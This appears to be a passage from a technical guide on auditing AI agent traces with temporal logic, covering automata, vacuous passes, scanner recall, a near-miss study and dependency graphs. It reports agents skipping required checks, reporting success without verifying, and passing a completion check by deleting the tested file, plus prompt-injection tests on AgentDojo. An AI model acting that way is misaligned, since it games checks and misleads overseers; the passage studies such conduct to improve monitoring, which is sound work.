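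### Compiling a rule into an automaton

A program usually checks a trace against an LTLf formula by turning the formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between states as it reads each event. Some states are accepting, and the trace satisfies the formula exactly if the automaton ends in one of them.

We write the rule that every refund is eventually checked as $R = \mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{check})$. Its automaton needs two states, "clear" when no check is outstanding and "owed" when one is. It starts in "clear".

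| Current state | Event contains a check | Event contains a refund but no check | Event contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear (accepting) | clear | owed | clear |
| owed | clear | owed | owed |

In the refund run, the automaton stays in "clear" through entry 5, moves to "owed" at entry 6, stays there at entry 7 and returns to "clear" at entry 8. Entry 9 leaves it there, so the run passes. The program reads the trace once and stores only the current state, however long the trace is.

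### Rewriting the rule after each event

The second method, *progression*, doesn't build a machine in advance. After each event it rewrites the formula into whatever the remaining events still have to satisfy. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, give a version for finite traces that marks the last event. If $\varphi^+$ stands for the rewritten form of $\varphi$, the main steps are:

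- a fact becomes "true" if the event contains it and "false" if not;
- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ becomes $\varphi^+ \vee \mathsf{F}\varphi$, so either $\varphi$ is satisfied from here or it has to come later;
- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ becomes $\varphi^+ \wedge \mathsf{G}\varphi$, so $\varphi$ has to hold from here and also at every later event;
- at the last event, $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ both become just $\varphi^+$, since nothing comes later.

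The condition "refund → F check" is the same as "¬refund ∨ F check". Entries 1 to 4 contain no refund and leave $R$ unchanged. The rewriting from entry 5 onward is as follows.

| Entry | Facts | Rewriting | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | email | $(\text{true} \vee \mathsf{F}\,\text{check}) \wedge R$ | $R$ |
| 6 | refund, timeout | $(\text{false} \vee \mathsf{F}\,\text{check}) \wedge R$ | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{check} \wedge R$ |
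| 7 | refund | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{check} \wedge (\mathsf{F}\,\text{check} \wedge R)$ | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{check} \wedge R$ |
| 8 | check | $\text{true} \wedge (\text{true} \wedge R)$ | $R$ |

At entry 6 the agent requests a refund, so $\neg\text{refund}$ becomes false and the obligation to check, $\mathsf{F}\,\text{check}$, remains. Entry 7 adds the same obligation, and the program drops the duplicate. The check at entry 8 meets the obligation. Entry 9 is the last event and contains no refund, so $R$ becomes true and the run passes. If the run had ended at entry 7, $\mathsf{F}\,\text{check}$ would have become false and the run would have failed.

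Only two different formulas appear in the right-hand column, and they match the automaton's two states. More generally, Winkler and colleagues explain that each rewritten formula, suitably simplified, corresponds to a state in the construction of the automaton. Progression computes only the states that this trace reaches.

### What the two methods cost

In the worst case, the size of the automaton grows like $2^{2^m}$ for a formula of length $m$. Once the automaton is built, checking each event takes very little time. Progression doesn't require building an automaton first, but a single step can double the length of the formula if the program doesn't simplify it.

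Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on real logs of business processes. They used a mining program to extract Declare constraints from each log, joined the constraints into one large formula, and gave each method 180 seconds to process a trace. Of 3,637 pairs of formula and trace, the automaton method finished 2,621 (72%) and progression finished 3,535 (97%). Where both finished, the automaton method was typically about twice as fast. It spent more than 90% of its time building the automaton, so a company that can reuse the automaton to check thousands of traces against the same rules may well prefer this method.

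Auditing finished traces should be much faster than these figures suggest. In the experiments, the program also had to check after every event whether any future event could still change the verdict, and those checks took 62% of the time in progression. An audit of a finished trace doesn't need them, and it can test each rule separately instead of joining all the rules into one formula.

If the trace is finished, the program needs neither method. It can start at the last entry and work backwards, recording whether each part of the formula is true at each entry. For example, "eventually check" is true at entry 7 if entry 7 is a check or if "eventually check" was recorded as true at entry 8. $R$ has five parts (refund, check, $\mathsf{F}\,\text{check}$, the condition and the whole), so nine entries need 45 values. The work grows with the length of the formula times the length of the trace.

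Rules with arithmetic widen the gap between checking a run in progress and checking a finished trace. Winkler and colleagues note that no program can decide, for every such rule, whether a run in progress could still satisfy or violate it. In a finished trace all the numbers are known, so the program only has to compare them.

How someone writes a rule can also affect how much computation it takes to compile the rule into an automaton. *Pure-past* formulas look back from the end of the trace, as in "whenever an email goes out, a scan has come before it". *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* reports that computing automata for these formulas takes exponentially less computation than for ordinary LTLf.

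### Finding the event responsible

If a checker reports only "fail" on a trace of several hundred events, a person has a lot to read to find the cause. With Declare, the checker can also report a result for each *activation*, an event that makes the rule apply. In Response(refund, check), each refund request is an activation. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) classifies each activation as a fulfilment or a violation, and one violation is enough for the trace to fail. Under the alternate version of the rule, the checker would report a violation at entry 6 and a fulfilment at entry 7. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) gives a similar example, a trace in which the first activation is a fulfilment and only the second is a violation.

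Counting activations also helps auditors interpret passes. A run with no refund satisfies Response(refund, check) even if the agent never checked anything. This is a *vacuous pass*, in which the trace satisfies the rule only because the situation it governs never arose. A checker can identify such passes by reporting "pass, 0 activations". If a shop's refund rule passes in every run, these counts may show that most of the runs involved no refund.

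More complicated formulas may have no obvious activation. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation that work for any LTLf formula. A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts from the trace that guarantees the verdict, whatever else happens in a trace of that length. A *minimal change* is a set of facts that would reverse the verdict if they were different. Neither set may include superfluous facts.

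In one example, a delivery robot must charge immediately after every low-battery signal. If a trace has two events and the signal comes at the second, that signal alone is a sufficient reason for the violation. The rule requires charging at the next event, and a "next" condition is false at the last event because no event follows it.

Suppose the shop in the refund run had the rule Response(edit, scan), which requires a scan after every edit. The run violates this rule. The sufficient reason consists of seven facts, which are the edit at entry 4 and the absence of a scan at each of entries 4 to 9. Changing any one of them would reverse the verdict, so a scan at entry 6 would satisfy the rule even though the agent had already sent the email at entry 5. This would be useless as advice to the agent, but it shows the shop that its rule is too weak and should require the scan before the email.

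A program can find one sufficient reason by starting with all the facts in the trace and trying to remove them one at a time, keeping a fact only if the verdict could change without it. Each attempt can be computationally hard in the worst case, and listing every explanation is harder. Fionda and colleagues tried to list every explanation for cases from six real event logs, and their program finished within the time limit in 1,053 of 3,422 cases. In the completed cases, the median sufficient reason contained 4 to 6 facts, depending on the log, which is short enough for a person to read. The median minimal change contained 12 to 20. Some cases had hundreds of different sufficient reasons, so an audit program should probably show only one or two.

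### Comparing a run with a reference

Current toolkits for testing agents mostly offer simpler checks than temporal logic. A developer lists the tool calls that a good run should contain, called the *reference trajectory*, and a program compares the agent's calls with that list. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes three ways to compare them. Exact matching, the default, accepts only the same calls in the same order. In-order matching allows other calls in between. Any-order matching also ignores the order. Google Cloud has the same three options, and MLflow, a toolkit for developing machine-learning systems, offers them through ADK's scorers. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has four modes, including an unordered one and a strict one that fixes the order of messages and tool calls.

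For the refund task, a reasonable reference trace would be plan, lookup, scan, email, refund, check. The table compares four other runs with that trace by tool name and order number, ignoring the email's text.

| Run | Acceptable to the shop? | Exact | In-order | Any-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order lookup times out and the agent repeats it | yes | reject | accept | accept |
| The agent refunds first, then scans, emails and checks | yes | reject | reject | accept |
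| The agent emails first and scans afterwards | no | reject | reject | accept |
| The agent also refunds order 18, which nobody asked for | no | reject | accept | accept |

None of the three modes classifies all four runs correctly. Exact matching rejects every run that differs from the reference, even when the difference is harmless. Any-order matching accepts all four. In-order matching rejects one good run because it forbids a harmless change of order, and accepts a bad one because it allows any extra call.

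Adding references helps only in small cases. If planning and lookup come first and the check comes last, the refund can go before the scan, between the scan and the email, or after the email, so in-order matching needs three references. With two emails, each needing its own earlier scan, the five middle steps can occur in $5!/(2\cdot 2) = 30$ acceptable orders. The rule with a variable covers the scans and emails in all of these orders with one formula.

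Arguments are harder to check. ADK's exact matching treats a different argument as a failure, so if the reference includes the text of the email, a run fails when the model words the same message differently.

Google Cloud also offers partial scores. *Precision* is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's calls that the agent made. By tool name alone, the original refund run has a precision of 7/8 and a recall of 1. Only `edit_draft` lowers the precision, because it is missing from the reference. The repeated refund doesn't, since `issue_refund` is in the reference. These scores are useful for comparing versions of an agent but don't show whether a run broke a rule.

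Averages can also hide violations. ADK gives each request in a conversation a score of 1 or 0 and compares the average with a threshold. A sample configuration in MLflow's documentation sets the threshold at 0.5, so an agent could depart from the reference on one request in a two-request conversation and still pass. For a rule about personal data, the threshold should be 1.

Reference matching is still a sensible choice when only one sequence is acceptable. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, and LangChain recommends it for well-defined workflows where the developer knows which calls to expect. ADK also suggests it for regression testing, to check whether an update has changed how the agent uses its tools. A mismatch is then a reason to check the run, though the new behaviour may be fine.

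## Checking that a required step took place

One of the shop's three rules is "The agent must scan outgoing mail for personal data." Whether the refund run passes depends on how strictly this rule is written, even though it looks like the easiest of the three to test.

### Tightening the scan rule

The table gives three versions, each stricter than the one before for a run that sends an email. The label $\text{clean}(x)$ is true at an event if `scan_pii` ran on the text $x$ there and returned "clean". As before, Sent is the list of texts the agent emailed.

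| Stage | Requirement | Formula | Verdict on the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scan occurs somewhere in the run. | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{scan}$ | pass (entry 3) |
| 2 | A scan comes before the first email. | $\neg\text{email}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{scan}$ | pass (entry 3 precedes entry 5) |
| 3 | Every text the agent sent had already come back clean from a scan. | $\forall x \in \text{Sent}:\ \neg\text{email}(x)\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{clean}(x)$ | fail (the agent sent draft B and scanned only draft A) |

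The stage-one rule accepts an agent that sent the email and scanned it afterwards. The stage-two rule rejects that, but it lets the agent send any text once any scan has run. Only the stage-three rule comes close to what the manager presumably meant.

The check must cover the scan's result as well as the text scanned. Suppose the agent had scanned draft B, received a warning about the phone number and sent the email anyway. The stage-three rule fails this run, but a rule that required only a scan of the same text would pass it. A scan that timed out doesn't count either, because it never returned "clean".

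If the scanner can give different answers for the same text, as a language model might, an agent could scan draft B three times, get "clean" only on the third, and still satisfy the first rule. The shop can prevent this with a second rule, $\forall x \in \text{Sent}:\ \mathsf{G}(\text{found}(x) \to \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{email}(x))$, which forbids emailing a text after any scan has found personal data in it.

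The manager probably also assumes that a positive scan would have stopped the email. No formula can test this on the refund run. One shop's harness might block the email after a positive scan, while another shop's agent ignores the scanner. If the scan comes back clean, both shops can produce the same nine entries, and a trace check must give identical traces the same verdict. To tell the shops apart, someone would have to read the harness's code or change the scanner's reply and run the agent again.

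Past runs with positive scans give some evidence. Suppose the shop finds 40 of them and the agent sent the text in none. An agent that ignores 7% of warnings would still produce such a record about one time in twenty ($0.93^{40} \approx 0.05$).

### Whether the scanner finds anything

A run that passes at stage three shows that the scanner returned "clean" for the text the agent sent. The text may still contain personal data, because scanners miss some of it. The usual measure of how much a scanner catches is *recall*, the share of the personal items in a text that it finds.

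*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five personal-data detectors on 1,000 artificial records, such as emails, chat transcripts and support tickets, in 25 languages. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines search patterns with a conventional language-processing program. GLiNER and OpenAI's Privacy Filter are models built to mark items in text, and the other two are general-purpose LLMs instructed to list personal data. The table shows their recall on the most sensitive items, such as a person's religion, health, criminal record or date of birth.

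| Detector | Recall | Missed out of 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.07 | 93 |
| GLiNER | 0.42 | 58 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.57 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 23 |

In this study, phone numbers belong to a less sensitive group. Across all groups, Presidio found 23% of the items that appeared in full and 2% of those that appeared only in part, such as the last four digits of a number. The LLMs found 78% and 84% of the partial items.

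What this means for the shop depends on how many of its emails contain personal data. Suppose it sends 1,000 emails, 50 of which contain one sensitive item each, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. With recall $r$, the number of these 50 that come back clean is

$$50 \times (1-r),$$

which is about 12 for the best detector in the table and about 47 for the worst. Yet with the best detector 98.8% of the "clean" results are correct, and with the worst 95.3% still are, because most of the emails had nothing in them to find. A shop that looked only at how often "clean" turned out to be right could easily keep a scanner that misses nearly everything.

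These figures may be too pessimistic for a scanner that only has to decide whether to stop an email. Vats and colleagues count an item as missed if the detector gives it the wrong type, but a scanner that labelled a phone number as an account number would still stop the email. An email with several items also gives the scanner several chances. If it misses each item independently with probability 0.23, it misses all three items in an email with probability $0.23^3 \approx 0.01$. Independence is doubtful, though, since a scanner that overlooks one foreign phone number will probably overlook the next.

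However, the test may have been easy for the LLMs. Vats and colleagues caution that artificial text often uses distinctive words for things like religion and health, and they have not yet shown that the detectors would rank the same way on real data.

Other tests give very different numbers. *PIIBench* (2026) reports a recall of 0.13 for Presidio when a match must have the right type and cover exactly the right characters. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) introduces a detector with a recall of 0.72 on legal documents and 0.68 on medical ones. The paper also reports a recall of 0.64 to 0.67 for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but about three-quarters of that filter's flags were wrong, so a shop using it might hold up many harmless emails.

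Tools for removing names and numbers from clinical notes do much better. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) lists recent results between 86% and 99.6% and treats about 95% as the practical benchmark, which still means missing about 5 items in 100.

Because these results differ so much, the shop can't assume its scanner will match the recall reported in a paper that tested other texts. It could put invented phone numbers and addresses into copies of its own emails and count how many the scanner finds.

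### Rules that never applied

The stage-three rule also passes in every run that sends no email, which is called a vacuous pass. The stage-one rule can't pass vacuously, because $\mathsf{F}\,\text{scan}$ fails whenever no scan ran, but for the same reason it also fails runs that had nothing to scan. Adding the condition "if the agent sends an email" removes those false alarms but allows vacuous passes.

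For the standard templates, a program can detect vacuous passes by counting activations, the events that make a rule apply. Another method replaces part of the formula. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) explain in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that a pass is vacuous if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything without changing the result. If that part occurs only once, the program needs to try just one replacement, "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy.

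For the stage-two rule, the program replaces "scan" with "false":

$$\neg\text{email}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{scan} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \neg\text{email}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{false}.$$

Since "false" never becomes true, the new formula means the agent never sends an email. The refund run violates it, so the scan mattered and the original pass was real. A run with no email satisfies both formulas, so its pass was vacuous. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies this idea to single recorded traces, for rules of the form "every request gets an acknowledgement".

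The method is less reliable if the part occurs more than once, as "scan" does in the Succession template. Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues (2018), in *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log*, avoid the problem by adding information to the rule's automaton about whether the trace interacts with the rule. The answer doesn't depend on how the formula is written, and their method also covers rules outside the standard templates. They found it harder to define *how often* an arbitrary rule applied, and argue that this generally requires extra information from whoever writes the rule.

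They also show how vacuous passes distort pass rates. In their example, a log contains 1,000 traces in which a patient eats and then measures their glucose, and one trace in which the patient drinks water and then measures their glucose. The rules "measure after eating" and "measure after drinking water" both hold in 100% of the traces, although the second applied to only one trace.

The shop's monthly report could mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 requests and sent an email in 60 of them.

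| Result of the stage-three rule | Runs |
|---|---|
| applied and satisfied | 48 |
| applied and violated | 12 |
| never applied | 940 |

Combining the first and last rows gives a pass rate of 98.8%, but only 80% of the runs in which the rule applied satisfied it. The combined rate would also rise if customers asked for fewer emails, even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

Elkoussy and Perez found a vacuous pass of this kind in their experiments with questions about program code. Their rule requires everything an answer names to appear in some tool result, so an answer that names nothing, such as a refusal, also passes. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Correct answers accounted for only 3.4 points of that rise, and Elkoussy and Perez attribute most of the gain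 to refusals. Refusing may well be better than guessing, but someone who saw only the score would think the model had started to look things up.

Their overall compliance score has the same weakness because it adds up the weights of all satisfied rules, including those that never applied. If only two of ten equally weighted rules applied and the agent broke one of them, the score would be 0.9.

An agent can also cause a vacuous pass itself. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examine programs that decide whether an agent has finished its work. They describe checks that an agent could pass by deleting the file the checks were supposed to test. In their own catalogue, they found 47 checks open to vacuous passes, in code that had already passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in the formats of its reference list,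 so it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports. For the shop, the remedy is a separate rule that an email must go out when a customer is owed one.

A rule passes vacuously when the situation it covers never arises. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote IBM researchers who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each such pass pointed to a real problem. A hardware verifier examines everything the design can do, so a rule that never applies is suspicious. A single agent run shows only one course of events, so a refund run without an email may just mean that nobody wanted one. But if the email rule never applied in a whole month, someone should investigate. A developer may have renamed `send_email` while the checker still looks for the old name.

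### Other calls that supply the same information

A checker can also wrongly report a step as missing when the agent did the equivalent another way. For example, an airline's agent can find the date of a booking by loading the whole reservation or by listing all the customer's reservations with their details. It can check whether a flight is available by requesting the flight's status or by searching for direct flights on that route. A rule that names only one of the two calls in each case fails agents that used the other.

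If the alternatives are few, the rule can list them. A shop that accepts an employee's approval in place of a scan could write

$$\forall x \in \text{Sent}:\ \neg\text{email}(x)\ \mathsf{W}\ (\text{clean}(x) \vee \text{approved}(x)).$$

Someone still has to decide which other calls count as the look-up. Each call on the list has to concern the same reservation and return the field that the policy depends on. If the list is too short, the checker raises false alarms, and if the list includes a call that doesn't return the needed field, the checker misses real omissions. A customer's own statement shouldn't be on the list, since the look-up is meant to check it.

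### The Near-Miss study

Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM Research built a checker that handles equivalent calls and used it to look for near-misses, which are runs that succeeded even though the agent skipped a required check. The refund run would be a near-miss if the phone number in draft B turned out to be the shop's own. In one of their examples, a patient booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. They report that nearly all LLM agents accepted this claim without verifying it.

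Their definition concerns each state-changing call $m$. Let $L(m)$ be the look-ups needed to decide whether the policy allows $m$, and for each look-up $\ell$ let $E(\ell)$ be the set of calls that supply the same information, including $\ell$ itself. The call is adequately informed if

$$\forall \ell \in L(m)\ \ \exists e \in E(\ell):\ e \text{ comes before } m.$$

A near-miss is a run that reaches the right final result even though at least one state-changing call fails this condition. A call can meet the condition even if the agent didn't use the information, or if the information was out of date by the time the agent acted.

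To find $L(m)$, the study uses ToolGuard, an earlier system in which a language model turns a company's written policy into small Python programs called guards. A guard normally runs before a tool call and blocks the call if it breaks the policy. Here the researchers run the guards on finished traces:

1. The checker finds a state-changing call in the trace, such as the cancellation of reservation 123.
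2. It loads the guard for cancellations and runs it with the same arguments.
3. The guard needs the booking date, so its code requests the details of reservation 123.
4. The checker searches the earlier part of the trace for this request or an equivalent one, and reports a near-miss if it finds neither.

The researchers tried two ways to do the search in step 4. In the *direct search*, a language model reads the earlier tool calls and tries to reconstruct the reply that the guard needs, and is instructed to ignore whatever the customer said. In the *code search*, a language model writes a search program for each look-up in advance, so a person can review and correct it before use.

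To compare them, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, 200 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent and 200 with Kimi K2.5. Precision is the share of reported near-misses that were real, and recall is the share of real near-misses that the checker reported.

| Search | Model used for it | Precision / recall, Claude's runs | Precision / recall, Kimi's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
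| Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Direct | GPT-5.1-Codex | 1.00 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Direct | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 1.00 |

The programs by GPT-5.1-Codex often missed look-ups that were in the trace. On Claude's runs, they reported about 34 near-misses, of which only 14 were real. The study therefore used the programs by Claude Sonnet 4, which had a perfect score. That score may overstate their accuracy, because 7% of 400 runs is only 28 near-misses, and a checker that finds 90% of near-misses on average would still find all 28 about one time in twenty.

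For the main experiment, six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times, which gives 200 runs per model, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

| Agent | Runs with state-changing calls | Near-misses as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% |

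Qwen's low near-miss rate is misleading because the 144 runs in the table must include many failed runs, which can't be near-misses. Qwen failed 61% of its tasks, so at most about 78 of its 200 runs succeeded. Its 12 or so near-misses are at least 15% of those successful runs. Rabinovich and colleagues also advise caution with the low rate, because Qwen often changed bookings without a reason in the policy or the task.

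The near-miss rate had no clear relation to how often a model openly broke the policy. GPT-5-chat had the lowest ratio of open violations but the highest rate of near-misses.

Most of the near-misses came from changing a customer's flights without checking that the new flight was available. The researchers had added the tool for looking up a flight's status because the benchmark lacked one. The agents were still at fault, since they could have used this tool or searched for flights, but the rates might have been lower with the original set of tools. In other cases the agent charged or refunded the payment method on the old reservation without checking that the method was still valid.

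The study has several other limits. A language model wrote the guards, so any mistake in a guard makes the count wrong. Only one person labelled the runs, so we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed. The rules cover when a tool may run but leave out other requirements, such as getting the customer's explicit consent first. All the tasks come from one simulated airline, and newer models may behave differently from the six tested.

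*PolicyGuide* (2026) extends the measure to other domains. It counts individual calls, so its percentages aren't comparable with those in the table. In successful runs, a standard agent made 25.4% of its state-changing calls without a required look-up in the airline tasks and 47.6% in a set of retail tasks. With the paper's own system, which guides the agent through the whole workflow, the figures fell to 15.6% and 34.7%. The rate was zero for every system in telecom tasks, but the paper warns that the test used there was too easy to satisfy to show that the agents were equally careful. The high retail figure is also hard to interpret without reading some of the flagged calls, because either a careless agent or a guard that requires unnecessary look-ups would raise it.

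## Checking the order of steps: plan, execute, verify

The shop's second rule is "The agent must plan, execute, then verify." To check it, someone has to decide which calls and messages in the trace count as planning, executing or verifying. The refund run seems to comply, since it opens with `write_plan` and its last tool call is `check_refund`, but several reasonable ways of classifying its nine entries lead to different verdicts.

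### Which events count

Planning is easy to find in a trace if the agent calls a tool to do it. But many agents plan in the text they write before a tool call, and the call records that Elkoussy and Perez use in AgentLTL leave that text out. A rule that checks those records for a plan would report it missing in every such run. A rule about the order of steps also doesn't compare the plan with what the agent did next. An agent could plan to look up a purchase, refund it without looking it up, and still pass the check.

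"Executing" could mean every tool call after the plan, or only the state-changing ones. The narrower meaning is probably what the manager had in mind. It covers entries 5, 6 and 7, which are the email and the two refund requests. (Entry 4 only edits a draft inside the harness.)

Verifying is harder to define. The table gives four definitions and the verdict each leads to.

| What counts as verifying | Entries that count | Verdict on the refund run |
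|---|---|---|
| a closing message that reports success | 9, if it does so | pass |
| any call that reads data after the last change | 8 | pass |
| for each thing changed, a call that reads it back | 8 for the refund, none for the email | fail |
| for each thing changed, a call that would reveal the likely errors | none | fail |

An agent's final message is weak evidence that it verified its work, because it may report success without checking. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence about multi-agent systems, stores agents' accounts of their own reasoning but never treats them as causes of later events, because such accounts are unreliable.

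In the last row, entry 8 no longer counts, because the status "refunded" wouldn't reveal a double payment after the timeout. A call that listed every payment for order 17 would reveal it.

The rule must also cover the result of the check. If `check_refund` had returned "not refunded" and the agent had closed the case anyway, the trace would still pass a rule that required only the call. The label "check" should be true only if the result matches what the agent was supposed to achieve, just as the scan rule required the result "clean".

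### Three versions of the rule

In the formulas below, $\text{change}(x)$ is true at a state-changing call that affects $x$, and $\text{check}(x)$ is true at a call that reads $x$ back and finds it correct. Without an $x$, the labels cover any change and any check. Changed lists the things the agent changed, here the email and order 17. For simplicity, entry 8 counts as a check of order 17 despite its weakness. The last column gives the verdict on a slightly better run, in which the agent also looks up the sent email right after entry 5.

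| Version | Formula | Refund run | Run with the email looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global sequence | $\mathsf{F}(\text{plan} \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{change} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{check}))$ | pass (entries 1, 5, 8) | pass |
| One check per state-changing call | $\forall x \in \text{Changed}:\ \mathsf{G}(\text{change}(x) \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{check}(x))$ | fail (email) | pass |
| A fresh check after every later change | $\forall x \in \text{Changed}:\ \mathsf{F}(\text{check}(x) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{change})$ | fail (email) | fail (the refund requests came after the email's check) |

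The global sequence is easy to satisfy. An agent that made twenty changes and checked one of them at the end would pass. An agent that paid the refund before writing a plan, then sent the email and checked something, would also pass. Adding $\neg\text{change}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{plan}$ rules out changes before the plan but still allows the nineteen unchecked changes.

Requiring a check for each state-changing call catches the unverified email, but it still lets entry 8 count as the check for both refund requests. The rule also doesn't require a plan, so the shop would need to add that requirement.

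The fresh-check version is too strict for the shop, because a refund can't alter an email that has already gone out. It suits an agent that edits program code, because if the agent changes another file after running the tests, the results no longer describe the program. A company could also list which changes affect each check, so that only those changes make it out of date.

### Steps that only some runs require

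Many procedures have branches, and a fair rule creates obligations only on the branch that applies. Suppose the shop wants the agent to look up a payment before repeating a request that timed out. Using $\mathsf{N}$ for the weak "next", which is true at the last event, this becomes

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{timeout} \to \mathsf{N}(\neg\text{refund}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{check})).$$

In the refund run, the timeout at entry 6 triggers the rule, and the repeated request at entry 7 violates it. If entry 6 had returned "ok", the rule would not have applied.

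AgentLTL has a built-in test for branches, $\text{BranchCalled}(t^+, t^-)$, which is true if the agent called tool $t^+$ and never called tool $t^-$. It works if whoever writes the rule knows in advance which branch applies. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's tasks, the agent receives the numbers 8, 2 and 46 and must send even numbers to `tool_b` and odd ones to `tool_c`. All three are even, so a call to `tool_c` is an error. With 8, 3 and 46, a correct run must call both tools, so this test would reject it. The rule would then have to apply to each number separately, which AgentLTL also allows.

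A company rarely knows in advance which branch a run will take, so the checker has to determine from the trace which branch applied. For example, if refunds over $100 need approval, the checker has to read the amount from the result of `get_order`. If the log leaves out results, as OpenTelemetry's does by default, the checker can't determine whether the agent needed approval.

### Calls that run at the same time

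All these formulas assume that events form a single sequence, but a model can request several calls in one message, and the harness may run them in parallel. Suppose an agent requests two calls together, one to scan a text and one to email it. The scan starts at 0.0 seconds and ends at 2.0, while the email starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.6. If the checker sorts the calls by start time, the scan comes first and the order rule passes, although the email went out before the scanner replied. The checker should instead test whether the scan ended before the email started. Even that test is unreliable if the two times come from different computers' clocks.

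Some events have no meaningful order at all. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, treat a run as a *partial order*, in which some pairs of events are ordered and others are not. They adapt the "happens-before" relation that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined for networks of computers. One event happens before another in any of these cases:

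- the same agent or tool produced both, in that order;
- the first is a message that an agent received before it produced the second;
- the first is a tool call and the second is its result, or something an agent produced after reading that result;
- a chain of such steps connects them.

Suppose the shop uses two agents. One scans and sends the email, and the other pays the refund and checks it. Neither reads the other's messages. The scan happens before the email and the refund before the check, but nothing determines whether the email or the refund comes first, so a log could list the four calls in six orders. The rule "scan before email" holds in all six, but "email before refund" holds in only one, so a checker that reads the log from top to bottom would pass or fail the second rule by chance.

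An audit would be more accurate if it reported a pass when the rule holds in every possible order, a failure when it holds in none, and "undetermined" otherwise. If the order matters for safety, "undetermined" should probably count as a failure, because nothing made the agents wait for each other.

### Dependency graphs

Forge, a system built by Palumbo and colleagues, first appeared in February 2026 as PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems). It records a graph of events, with an arrow from one event to a later one if the later one *may* depend on the earlier one. A call's possible causes are all the events with a path of arrows leading to it.

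Users write rules about these causes in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. One rule covers an agent that reads a document from outside the company, then a secret file, and then tries to email someone outside. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because this definition refers to itself, it covers chains of events of any length, through any number of agents. The same kind of definition tracks secrets, and Forge blocks an outgoing email that is both tainted and dependent on a secret.

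An auditor could also use such a graph after the run. Suppose one agent scans a draft email and another sends it without receiving the scan result. If the log lists the scan first, an order rule passes, but a rule that requires a clean scan among the email's causes correctly fails, because the scan couldn't have stopped the email.

The graph helps less when a single agent does everything. Forge treats each model message as dependent on the whole conversation the model was given. In the refund run, the scan of draft A therefore counts as a possible cause of the email with draft B, so a rule that only requires a scan among the causes passes. The shop still needs the rule that compares the scanned text with the sent text. *HANSARD* mentions the same difficulty, that anything in a shared context could have caused any later action, and concludes that the full graph is too large to use without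 pruning.

Extra arrows make Forge block too much, and missing arrows hide possible causes. Palumbo and colleagues tested Forge on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which the text an agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. Compared with prompting alone, their rules cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that policy compliance rose from 48% to 93% with the earlier PCAS version.

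Forge is guaranteed to enforce a policy only if it intercepts every relevant action and the recorded events and dependencies are accurate. An ordinary log may not be enough to rebuild the dependency graph afterwards. For example, the parent identifiers in OpenTelemetry spans show which operation started a call, but not which earlier results were in the model's context when it requested the call.

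### Measuring how far a run is from the procedure

A trace either passes or fails a rule. Process mining, the analysis of logs from business software, also has a measure of distance called *alignment*. Given a trace and a model of the allowed sequences, a program finds the insertions and deletions with the lowest total penalty that turn the trace into an allowed sequence.

Suppose the model allows only the sequence plan, scan, email, refund, check, and a run has the events plan, email, scan, refund, refund. In the table, a dash in the top row means the program inserts an event, and a dash in the middle row means it deletes one. Each change counts as 1.

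| Trace | plan | – | email | scan | refund | refund | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | plan | scan | email | – | refund | – | check |
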